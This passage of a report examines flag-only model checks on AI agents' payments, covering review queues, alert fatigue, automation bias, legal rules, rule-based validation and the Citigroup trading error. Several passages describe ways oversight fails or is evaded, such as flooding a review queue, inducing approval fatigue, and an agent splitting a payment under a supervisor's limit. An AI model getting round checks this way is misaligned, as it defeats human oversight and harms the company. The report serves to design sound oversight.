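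How the company calculates the limit matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose it finds four errors among 500 unflagged outputs. The standard limit in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* would be 6.9%, which would fail the test. One method in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an exact binomial calculation, which would give about 1.8% and pass.

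More labelled examples can also reduce the number of cases sent on. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap model judged other models' answers and sent uncertain cases to a stronger one. With 96 labelled examples to set the threshold for sending a case on, it typically sent 32% of cases. With 384 examples, it sent 13%, and the error rate fell from 5.2% to 2.9%. At 10,000 outputs a day, that would mean 1,900 fewer flags a day.

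Like the confidence gates described earlier, these methods work only if new outputs resemble the labelled ones, and they don't certify any single output. The company can use their guarantees to describe the errors that remain after its check, but not as a reason to stop reviewing baseline cases.

### When the queue is full

Waits grow quickly even before a review team reaches full capacity. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. If a team can review 600 flags a day, going from 540 to 594 flags a day makes the average wait 11 times as long. At 610 flags a day, the backlog grows for as long as flags keep arriving at that rate.

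Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate when a language model should pass a question to human experts whose queue is limited. The best threshold for deferring depends on both the backlog and the model's accuracy. When the queue is full, the user gets the model's answer. That may be acceptable for a question-answering assistant, but in a flag-only design it would release a flagged output without review.

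An operator could raise the threshold for flagging new outputs as the backlog grows. The check would still be flag-only, because the baseline cases would still go to a person. But a fraudster could then fill the queue with suspicious invoices and send the important one once the threshold has risen.

Slowing the agents down is safer. If the team has time for only 300 flags a day, the company can let the agents produce about 4,900 outputs instead of 10,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. Above that load, the system should add delays or pause low-priority agents unless the company adds reviewers. Hiring helps only for a limited time if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling the staff would be enough for 2.6 years.

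The team can also review the most valuable flags first. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if there is time for k reviews, the best choice is the k cases with the largest expected saving. For a payment, the expected saving depends on the amount as well as the risk of error. The remaining flagged outputs stay on hold. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) likewise ranks alarms for people to review without cancelling any.

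*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also considers how easily a reviewer can correct an error. In its test, half of the 720 answers were wrong, and there was time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that could be corrected from the available evidence. Ranking by risk, severity and ease of correction selected about 102 such errors, but left more of the severe errors unreviewed. The paper's measure does not count the benefit of stopping a wrong answer without correcting it. A manager can refuse a bad payment without correcting it, so ease of correction should count for less when checking payments.

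Some holds will still run out of time. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires every hold to have a deadline and a stated outcome if nobody acts by then. The system may refuse the action, pass it to someone with more authority or record it as unresolved, but may not carry it out. If new information arrives during the hold, the system runs all its checks again, in case someone has withdrawn a permission. In a flag-only design, the repeated checks can't cancel the original flag.

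Refusing unreviewed outputs at the deadline also blocks correct ones. If the team reviews 300 of each day's 610 flags, chosen at random, and the company refuses the other 310 outputs, about 249 of those refused will be correct. The company should tell the people affected and let them resubmit, with the original flag still attached.

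## What do people do with a flag, and with the absence of one?

Reviewers react to the check, although the calculations so far assume that they are equally likely to catch an error whether or not the check flagged it. A finance manager who has opened forty needless flags may approve the next one without reading it. This is called alert fatigue, or approval fatigue when the alerts are requests for permission. A manager who sees no flag may assume that the invoice is in order. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated signal, or its absence, with less scrutiny than the case needs.

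Alert fatigue wastes the check's flags. Treating the absence of a flag as approval also weakens the review the company did before adding the check. Suppose 100 of the invoices that the manager has to sign anyway (the set B) are wrong, and the manager catches 70 of them without help. The company then adds a check that flags 60 of the 100.

| Manager's behaviour | Caught among the 60 flagged | Caught among the 40 unflagged | Total |
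|---|---|---|---|
| No check in use | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Reads flagged invoices more closely and the rest as before | 51 | 28 | 79 |
| Reads flagged invoices more closely and skims the rest | 51 | 12 | 63 |
| Waves half of the flagged errors through and reads the rest as before | 30 | 28 | 58 |

All 100 invoices reach the manager in every row, so the program's log would show that the guarantee held. But in the third row the company catches fewer errors than it did without a check, even though the code is the same, because the manager has largely stopped reviewing unflagged invoices before signing them.

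Let d be the share of errors the manager catches without a check, d₁ the share among flagged errors and d₀ the share among unflagged ones. With s again for the check's sensitivity, the company gains only if

s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₀ > d.

A manager who catches 70% of invoice errors without an automated check may catch fewer with one. If the check flags 60% of the errors and the manager catches 85% of those, the manager also has to catch more than 47.5% of the unflagged errors to do better than before. A manager who skims the unflagged invoices and catches only 30% of their errors would catch 63% of all errors.

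Medicine has the best measurements of both habits, but its automated checks review people's work, not an AI's. A manager who gets a flag on an AI agent's payment knows less about the case than a doctor who gets an alert about a prescription. The manager also has less pride at stake than the doctor, who may not want to admit a mistake. The medical figures therefore show that both habits exist and can be strong, but not how often finance managers will fall into them.

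### Waving flags through

Hospital ordering systems warn doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings, depending on the study. Pharmacists and physicians who later examined the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

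A high override rate is therefore not always a bad sign. In one intensive-care study in the review, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. In a study of outpatients, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. If the overrides the experts examined were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 10 of every 100 dose alerts and 55 of every 100 kidney alerts. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

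Doctors learn to dismiss alerts because most alerts give them no reason to act. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts may be higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding then becomes a habit and clinicians miss alerts that could have prevented harm. The flag precision calculated in the previous section therefore affects how many errors people miss, as well as how much staff time flags take.

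People do not always tire of flags. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, compared with 96% for other patients, a figure calculated from the published counts.

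Clinicians evidently had a reason for many of these overrides, and "patient tolerated before" is also one of the most common reasons in the review by Poly and colleagues. A finance manager might similarly dismiss a flag because the company has paid Furui Bearings thirty times without trouble. That history is a sensible reason to dismiss a flag about an unusual amount, but a dangerous one when the flag is about a new account number, because a fraudster who impersonates a known supplier relies on it.

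### Getting people to act on flags

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, changed how its staff responded to flags. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, AI Consult, in which a language model reads the clinician's notes at several points during a visit. The tool returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem. A red alert pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

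In a study of nearly 40,000 visits, Penda assigned half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to use the tool. For the others, it ran unseen, so Penda knew which alerts they would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

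Clinical errors followed a similar pattern. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main period that followed, they made 12.7% fewer treatment errors and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, judged the errors from the written notes.

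Penda made several changes at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of coaching. Better notes may also explain part of the improvement, and pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, not a significant difference. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. Even so, the unresolved alerts are good evidence that a pop-up people must acknowledge can have almost no effect until someone follows up on how they respond.

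Radiologists in PRAIM, a German breast-cancer screening study, rejected about half the flags they saw. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, including 260,739 in the group screened with AI support. The software has a "safety net" that works much like a flag-only check. The radiologist first reads the images without it. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the software rates the images as highly suspicious, an alert marks the area and prompts a second look.

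Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, so it is unclear how often the rejections were right. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

After adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, and some authors work for its maker, Vara. A randomised trial would be stronger evidence of the overall benefit. The 204 cancers are more direct evidence, because in each case the radiologist had already called the images unsuspicious.

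### Reading silence as approval

Long before the current AI models, radiologists used software called computer-aided detection to mark suspicious areas on mammograms. They usually read the images first, then turned on the marks and looked again. For this to work as a flag-only check, the radiologist must never drop a finding because the software left it unmarked.

*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a study of mammograms from 1996, included 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones. Readers' decisions to recall a woman for more tests were strongly associated with the software's marks in both groups. That doesn't prove that readers followed the marks, because the software may mark the same features that readers would find suspicious anyway. Laboratory experiments are better evidence. In experiments cited in *The message matters* (Patterson and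 Kunar, 2024), people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software.

Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments to test whether the wording of the message matters. Across the experiments, 152 people who were not medical experts each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software's message was right on about two-thirds of the images. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software detected a possible cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, so the software also labeled some images as free, or probably free, of cancer.

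Participants missed more cancers when every image had a message. The difference in miss rates between cancers the software had flagged and those it hadn't was also larger. They missed the fewest with a definite message, "Cancer Present", that appeared only on suspicious images. Patterson and Kunar had expected people to search more thoroughly when no message marked an image as clear. The study had no comparison group without software, and radiologists may behave differently, but the result favours a check that shows only flags over one that also marks items as clear.

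Professional readers can also become less suspicious with AI support. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. Without AI they flagged 444 examinations and found 318 of the 379 cancers. With AI they flagged 352 and found 295, which means 69 fewer false flags but 23 more missed cancers. Used alone, the AI flagged fewer examinations and found fewer cancers than the unaided radiologists, so the radiologists seem to have moved towards its judgement. The danger for a flag-only check is that this kind of shift stops people from raising objections they would otherwise have raised.

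At Penda, errors were common even after a green result. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits whose last result for diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of those whose last result for treatment was green. For the choice of medical tests, errors were about as common after green (30.7%) as after red (29.4%). The study did not measure whether clinicians thought less carefully after a green result. If they did, the harm wasn't large enough to cancel the tool's overall benefit.

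### People who review AI work

Most of the evidence on AI outputs is weaker. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for being mostly either conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that uses an artificial task, but the task closely resembles reviewing an agent's work after an automated check has raised no flag.

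Researchers gave 36 people who knew basic Python six programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it contained a mistake that made an automated test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a mistake that the test didn't catch. The researchers told participants beforehand that the test covered only basic functions and could miss errors.

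Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent mistakes for which there was a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent mistake and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though repairing the code may account for some of that difference. Beginners caught 16.7% of the silent mistakes and advanced programmers caught 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

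The passing test encouraged reliance more than the absence of a flag would, because participants saw a positive result and needed one to finish the task. They also had no money or customers at risk. Still, most of them relied on the test despite an explicit warning about its limits.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came right after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, a manager who has just caught a bad payment will read the next invoice closely but relax soon after.

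Requests to approve an agent's actions cause fatigue too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that users who get used to confirmation prompts start approving them without scrutiny. The document also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates that attackers will create this fatigue on purpose. An attacker could send a company a stream of odd but harmless invoices, wait for the manager to tire of the flags, and then send a fraudulent one.

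Fatigue, like the crowding out described earlier, can make sending more actions to a person less safe than sending fewer, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. The paper also reports that reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). Managers may likewise disagree about whether a flag is needed. Improving the model will not remove that disagreement, but a written policy on what counts as a valid objection might reduce it.

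### How human review shrinks

After a company adds a check, its ordinary review can shrink in small steps that each seem reasonable. People first spend less time on unflagged cases. In PRAIM, the software also tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal". Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read a tagged examination and 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert. Tagged images are probably easier, so the shorter time alone doesn't show carelessness.

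The published counts allow a rough test of whether radiologists pay less attention to examinations tagged "normal". In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the tag, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, whose radiologists used other software, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The lower rate would fit a loss of attention, but the question is still open because the numbers are small, the groups were not randomly assigned, and the AI group recalled slightly more of its tagged women for further tests (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which doesn't fit that explanation.

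People also reorganise their work around the check. The PRAIM software offered a list of only the "normal" examinations for fast reading, and some radiologists read that list first, then switched to other software for the rest. An accounts department could easily do the same by sorting invoices into a flagged stack and a stack for quick signatures.

The last step is to stop reviewing the unflagged cases. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. These figures make a serious case for dropping the review. But the "normal" tag would then clear examinations, and screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among them. The clinic would also lose its usual way of noticing that the software was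 getting worse, because it would learn of misses only when a woman developed symptoms or returned for her next screening.

Each step becomes easier when the system works well. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers can eventually lose the skill and knowledge they need to judge the outputs. A company that later wants to restore full review may find that its managers can no longer recognize a bad invoice.

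### Remedies with some evidence

Having the person judge first is the best-supported remedy. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier laboratory work in which people found the most cancers when they read the image before seeing the software's marks. PRAIM's safety net used the same order. In a payment system, the manager would record a decision on each invoice before seeing whether the check had flagged it. If the manager approved a flagged invoice, the program would show the flag and hold the payment until the manager made a second decision. This should reduce the influence of a flag, or the lack of one, on the first reading, but a manager who counts on a later alert might still read less carefully, and PRAIM did not test for that.

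This order is easy to arrange for baseline cases, which reach the manager whether or not the check flags them. A payment that would otherwise have gone straight through reaches the manager only because the check flagged it, so the manager can tell it was flagged from seeing it in the queue. To hide the flag, the company has to mix in some unflagged payments of the same kind.

There is little evidence about hiding flags in this way. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a system that sends suspicious and uncertain images to a radiologist without revealing the AI's classification. But the simulation used decisions that radiologists had already made without AI, so it can't show whether hiding the classification changes their decisions.

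Mixing in correct outputs has a drawback, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared readings of the same examinations in ordinary screening and in a test where half of them showed cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists flagged 34% of these examinations and found 64% of the cancers. In the test, other radiologists working without AI flagged 59% and found 84%, but they also wrongly flagged 33% of the healthy women, compared with 4% in ordinary screening. The readers and conditions differed, so prevalence may not explain the whole change. A company that adds many good payments to the queue should still expect its manager to become less suspicious. Planting some known bad payments might counteract this, but would lead to more needless refusals.

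Showing the grounds for a flag takes little effort and gives the manager something specific to verify, but the direct evidence that it helps is weak. Poly and colleagues recommend explaining why an alert appeared, though their review didn't test this. In the programming experiment, the visible failures came with a comment that named the problem, so it's unclear how much the comment itself helped.

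The experiments by Patterson and Kunar also support leaving unflagged cases unmarked. Penda initially left them unmarked but found that clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, so it added a green tick. A payment screen could avoid both problems by showing nothing from the check until the manager has recorded a decision.

Feedback may also help. In the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three, and the share of silent mistakes they caught rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Everyone got the feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so an operator shouldn't take a reviewer's confidence as a sign of a good review.

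### When the law counts a review as human

European data protection law treats a decision differently if no person really took part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The right belongs to individuals, so it wouldn't cover a payment to a company such as Furui Bearings.

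Suppose a bank's AI refuses loan applications automatically, and a flag-only check sends doubtful refusals to a loan officer. The unflagged refusals are still solely automated, because only a second model has checked them, so the bank needs one of the exceptions for them. Sending every refusal to the officer hardly helps if the officer signs the unflagged ones unread, because guidance from the European data protection authorities requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

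SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued before the EU Court of Justice that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract (case C-634/21).

The ruling concerned a credit score, and whether it applies to a flag is uncertain. But by the same reasoning, a check could count as making the decision if an officer refused nearly everyone it flagged. A similar question would arise if the officer approved everyone it didn't flag, although approved applicants have less reason to complain. Records of how often the officer departs from the check would help the bank show that a person makes the decisions.

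Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and providers must supply the system in a way that enables them to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, but not ordinary supplier payments.

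These duties don't apply yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Under the new timetable, the rules for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028.

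A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a notice that the check can miss errors. Dissanayake and colleagues gave their participants much the same warning, and the participants still missed 43 of the 71 silent mistakes.

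## How do model checks compare with rule-based validation?

A rule in ordinary code works the same way no matter how tired the manager is. For example, a payment system can refuse every transfer above a supervisor's limit without anyone having to notice the problem. Most payment systems already have such rules, so a company adding a model check needs to know which errors those rules already stop.

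### Six kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example for the Furui payment | What a pass proves | A wrong payment that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and format | The account number has valid check digits | The entry has the right form | One to a fraudster's own account |
| Range | The amount is between 1 and 500,000 | The amount isn't absurd | One for 68,400 instead of 86,400 |
| Cross-field consistency | Net amount plus tax equals the total | The figures agree with each other | One for goods that never arrived |
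| Match with a reference record | The account number is the one in the supplier records | The two entries agree | One to a false account that is also in the records |
| Cumulative limit | Furui's payments this month total less than 300,000 | The total is within the limit | A second payment of the same invoice |
| Permission | The amount is within the approver's stored limit | The stored limit allows it | One approved under an outdated limit |

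The format rule catches nearly all typing errors in account numbers but doesn't detect fraud. International bank account numbers contain two check digits, which code verifies with a division by 97, and a number made of random digits passes only about one time in 97. A fraudster's account number always passes because it is a real account number.

The permission rule would stop the agent's mistake in the Furui case if the stored limit is 50,000. But the new limit came in a change notice written in ordinary prose, so someone has to copy it into the system. If nobody does, the rule compares 86,400 with the old limit of 100,000 and lets the approval through, which is the same mistake the agent made.

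An agent could also split the payment into two of 43,200, each within the supervisor's limit. A permission rule that checks one payment at a time would pass both, but a rule that adds up the payments for each invoice would stop the second.

A hard rule states a condition that every correct payment has to meet. Let K be the set of correct payments and Rᵢ the set that passes rule i. If the rules are well chosen, then

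K ⊆ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Each new rule can reject more wrong answers, but no number of rules can show that only correct answers still pass. In an example from Handschuh and colleagues, a ledger showed 12,340 francs, the bank statement showed 12,300, and a model proposed five possible causes. A rule rejected any cause whose amount wasn't 40 francs. Four causes passed, including an unrecorded deposit, which would have made the bank balance higher than the ledger's instead of lower. A second rule about the direction of the difference would have rejected that cause, but only if someone had thought to write it.

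### Hard and soft edits in official statistics

Statistical offices have tested survey answers against rules, which they call edits, for decades. A hard edit is one that no correct answer can break, while a soft edit is one that correct answers break only rarely. The United Nations handbook *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) includes examples of both. One hard edit requires the areas of a farm's fields to add up to its total area. Limits calculated from earlier surveys are soft edits, because a farm may have had an unusual year. The handbook describes programs that show staff each suspicious answer and let them correct it or override the error flag.

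Some soft edits flag values that change too little. The US Department of Agriculture tested whether the reported total weight of slaughtered hogs changed enough from week to week. The number of hogs might stay nearly the same, but an unchanging weight suggests that someone copied last week's answer. A company could use the same check to flag an electricity bill that is identical to the cent for six months.

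When a record breaks an edit, someone has to work out which entry is wrong. Fellegi and Holt published a method for this in a 1976 paper, which the United Nations handbook reprints in full. The method finds the smallest set of entries a program could change so that the record satisfies every edit. *The Use of Implied Edits and Set Covering in Automated Data Editing*, a US Census Bureau introduction to the method, describes its most important feature as considering all the entries at once.

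Suppose Furui's invoice shows a net amount of 80,000, tax of 6,400 and a total of 84,600, because someone swapped two digits. There are two edits:

net + tax = total

tax = 8% × net

The invoice breaks the first edit and satisfies the second. Changing only the net amount can't repair it, because the first edit would require 78,200 and the second 80,000. Changing only the tax fails for a similar reason. Changing the total to 86,400 satisfies both edits, so the total is probably the wrong entry.

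A program can find this by deriving two more edits from the first two. Eliminating the tax gives total = 1.08 × net, and eliminating the net amount gives total = 13.5 × tax. The invoice breaks both as well. At least one entry in every broken edit has to change, and only the total appears in all three.

In a payment system, this method could show the manager where to look, but a person should make the correction. The method can't detect a fraudster who raises the net amount, the tax and the total together, because such an invoice breaks no validation rule.

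Statistical offices learned that they could have too many edits, a problem statisticians call over-editing. Staff spent time on errors that hardly affected the published totals, the figures came out late, and some staff "corrected" answers that were unusual but true. One remedy in the United Nations handbook is to look at the totals first and trace only the serious inconsistencies back to individual records. De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus (2012) also discuss selective editing, in which a score determines which records staff examine.

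A typical score multiplies the difference between the reported and expected values by the number of farms that the record represents. If a record represents 50 farms and reports 400 acres where the office expected 380, the possible error in the national total is 1,000 acres. That is 0.05% of a total of two million acres, so the office can leave it alone. A company can't ignore payment errors on the same grounds, because overpaying Furui by 1,000 is still harmful even if the company underpays another supplier by the same amount. But the lesson of over-editing still applies, since each additional soft rule uses up reviewers' time.

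### Citigroup's order of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million. The trader typed that value into the field for the number of units, and the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth US$444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later investigated how part of that order reached the market.

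The firm's order system had hard blocks and soft blocks, and traders could override only the soft ones. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order set off 711 alerts, 65 of them from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. All of them appeared in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, so reading every line would have taken about 40 screens. The trader overrode the soft warnings without noticing the mistake, then clicked "OK" on a second window that showed the total of what remained, about US$196 billion.

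The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the sums at each stage.

| Control | Amount stopped (US$ billion) | Amount left (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 444 |
| Two hard blocks in the order system | 248 | 196 |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | 0 | 196 |
| Blocks in the trading system | 7 | 189 |
| Suspensions while the orders were running | 163 | 26 |

The trading system split the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. This gave the trader time to discover the error and cancel the orders after 14 minutes, by which time the firm had sold US$1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost US$48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million for failings in its controls.

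The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, while the soft warnings stopped none of it. Better-chosen hard blocks would have stopped all of it. The limit for each stock was US$2 billion, so an order of the basket's average size, about US$1.3 billion, passed. The trader had intended an average of about US$166,000. The firm later reduced the limit to US$250 million. The London desk also had no limit on the value of a whole basket, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. Any basket limit below US$444 billion would have stopped the whole order at the start.

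Staff who monitored trading didn't catch the mistake either. One team did not react to 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

A soft block resembles a flag, but the firm let the person who had made the mistake dismiss it. A flag-only check should send the payment to someone other than the person or agent who proposed it. The reviewer also needs to see the main objection first, which in this case was the basket's total value. A model might have picked that out, but a fixed limit would certainly have stopped the order, so the incident is a better argument for the missing rule than for a model check.

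Hard blocks can also cause losses. The PRA describes an earlier incident, in May 2018, in which a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank to the same Citigroup firm. The firm had to buy and sell that number of shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange applied its limit of €20 million to each order separately and rejected both. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it in two. An order for 2,000,000 shares reached the closing auction with no price limit and no matching sale. It pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost US$2.7 million.

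### Rules and models side by side

| | Rules | Model check |
|---|---|---|
| What they can read | Fields with a fixed meaning, such as an amount | Also free text, such as a purpose line or a change notice |
| Repeatability | The same input and records give the same result | The result can vary between calls or after a model update |
| Explanation | The condition that failed | A stated reason, which may be wrong |
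| Unforeseen errors | Caught only if they happen to break an existing rule | Sometimes caught |
| Upkeep | Staff write the rules and update limits and records | Staff update the documents and measure error rates again after changes |
| Cost and delay | Very little per payment | A fee and a wait for each call |
| Behaviour in an outage | They run as long as the payment system and its records do | No verdict, so the payment waits or only the rules apply |
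| May a pass clear an output? | In narrow cases | Never, in a flag-only design |

The difference in repeatability affects how a company can test each kind of check. It can run a new rule on last year's payments and know exactly which ones the rule would have stopped. But a model's answers can depend on details that shouldn't matter. In 2023 research that Handschuh and colleagues cite, a strong model comparing pairs of answers kept the same verdict only about two-thirds of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Storing every reply with the model's name and input helps an auditor see what happened, but doesn't show what the model will reply next time.

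Putting the company's rules into the model's prompt, so that one check does everything, works for short lists but becomes unreliable with longer ones. Handschuh and colleagues tested a model on simulated interviews in which it had to apply the rules itself. It was right in at least 58 of 60 cases when the interviews had up to 48 questions, but in only 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. They classed 45 of the 50 errors in the two longest versions as unsafe. When code applied the rules and the model only handled the language, all 770 runs were correct.

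Models are especially poorly suited to checking cumulative limits because the check depends on a complete list. In another of their tests, a model answered ten questions about a collection of 100 agreements. Six of the questions asked for an exhaustive list, and a model working alone at a low effort setting got none of those six exactly right. When the model extracted facts from the documents and code compiled the lists, all ten answers were correct. The extraction cost 43.6 cents once, while the model working alone cost 1.2 cents per question. If later answers from the code cost nothing, the extraction pays for itself after about 36 questions.

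For small jobs, writing rules may not be worth the trouble. On a clean set of five documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs, cost less than half as much as the combined system, and took a third of the time.

Both kinds of check need maintenance. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* warns that a large collection of if-then rules would be hard to design. Limits can also become outdated. Early in the Covid pandemic, a Citigroup firm loosened the control that suspended live orders because markets were volatile, and according to the FCA it then failed to review whether the control was still effective. A model check doesn't need a new rule for each new trick, but the company using it has to measure its errors again whenever the provider changes the model.

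A model can help write the rules. In a test of the drafting system mentioned earlier, Handschuh and colleagues gave a model the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt". All five runs ended with a rule that passed all six hidden cases, though two runs needed one correction each. The sentence was easy, and a draft can still be wrong in situations the test cases don't cover.

Rules can also fail to produce a result. If one rule holds payments above 5,000 and another releases payments up to 5,000, neither applies to a payment with no amount. Handschuh and colleagues therefore recommend a cautious default for the rules as well as for the model.

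### Errors in the rules themselves

As a set of rules grows, it can contain mistakes of its own. A rule that sends payments above 100,000 to the board never takes effect if an earlier rule refuses everything above 50,000. Rules can also contradict each other or leave gaps, for example when nobody has written a limit for a new type of supplier.

Handschuh and colleagues planted one fault in each of a series of policies and compared two ways of finding it. The first was a static check, in which ordinary code examines the structure of the rules without running them. The second was a review by a model of the policy, which took the form of formal rules, program code or a written prompt. The static checks found every planted structural fault, however many rules there were, and needed no model calls.

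The model reviews almost always found contradictions and references to unknown facts, but they did much worse on rules that could never take effect. With 64 rules in a policy, reviews of code and prompts found such a rule in only two or three of ten policies. Missing rules were even harder to find. The model identified the gap in three of ten reviews of formal rules and in none of the reviews of code or prompts. Ten reviews is a small sample (the 95% interval for three out of ten is about 7% to 65%), but Song's reviewers had a similar weakness with missing functions.

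A model that has read the existing rules may not notice that one is missing. If the rules form a table, code can list every combination of payment type, supplier type and amount band, and report those without a rule. A person or a model can then suggest the missing rules.

### What rules and a model miss together

The best evidence for using rules and a model together comes from projects at Hack Apertus, a series of Swiss hackathons using the open Apertus models. In one of these projects, the invoice project described earlier, either the code checks or the model could stop a payment. That project's counts come from synthetic invoices and from tests that Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun.

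| Invoices that must not be paid | First set (300) | Earlier blind set (600) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the model alone | 178 | 337 |
| Paid by the code checks alone | 89 | 174 |
| Paid by the combination | 0 | 29 |
| Expected from the combination if the misses were unrelated | 53 | 98 |
| Stopped by both the model and the code | 33 | 118 |

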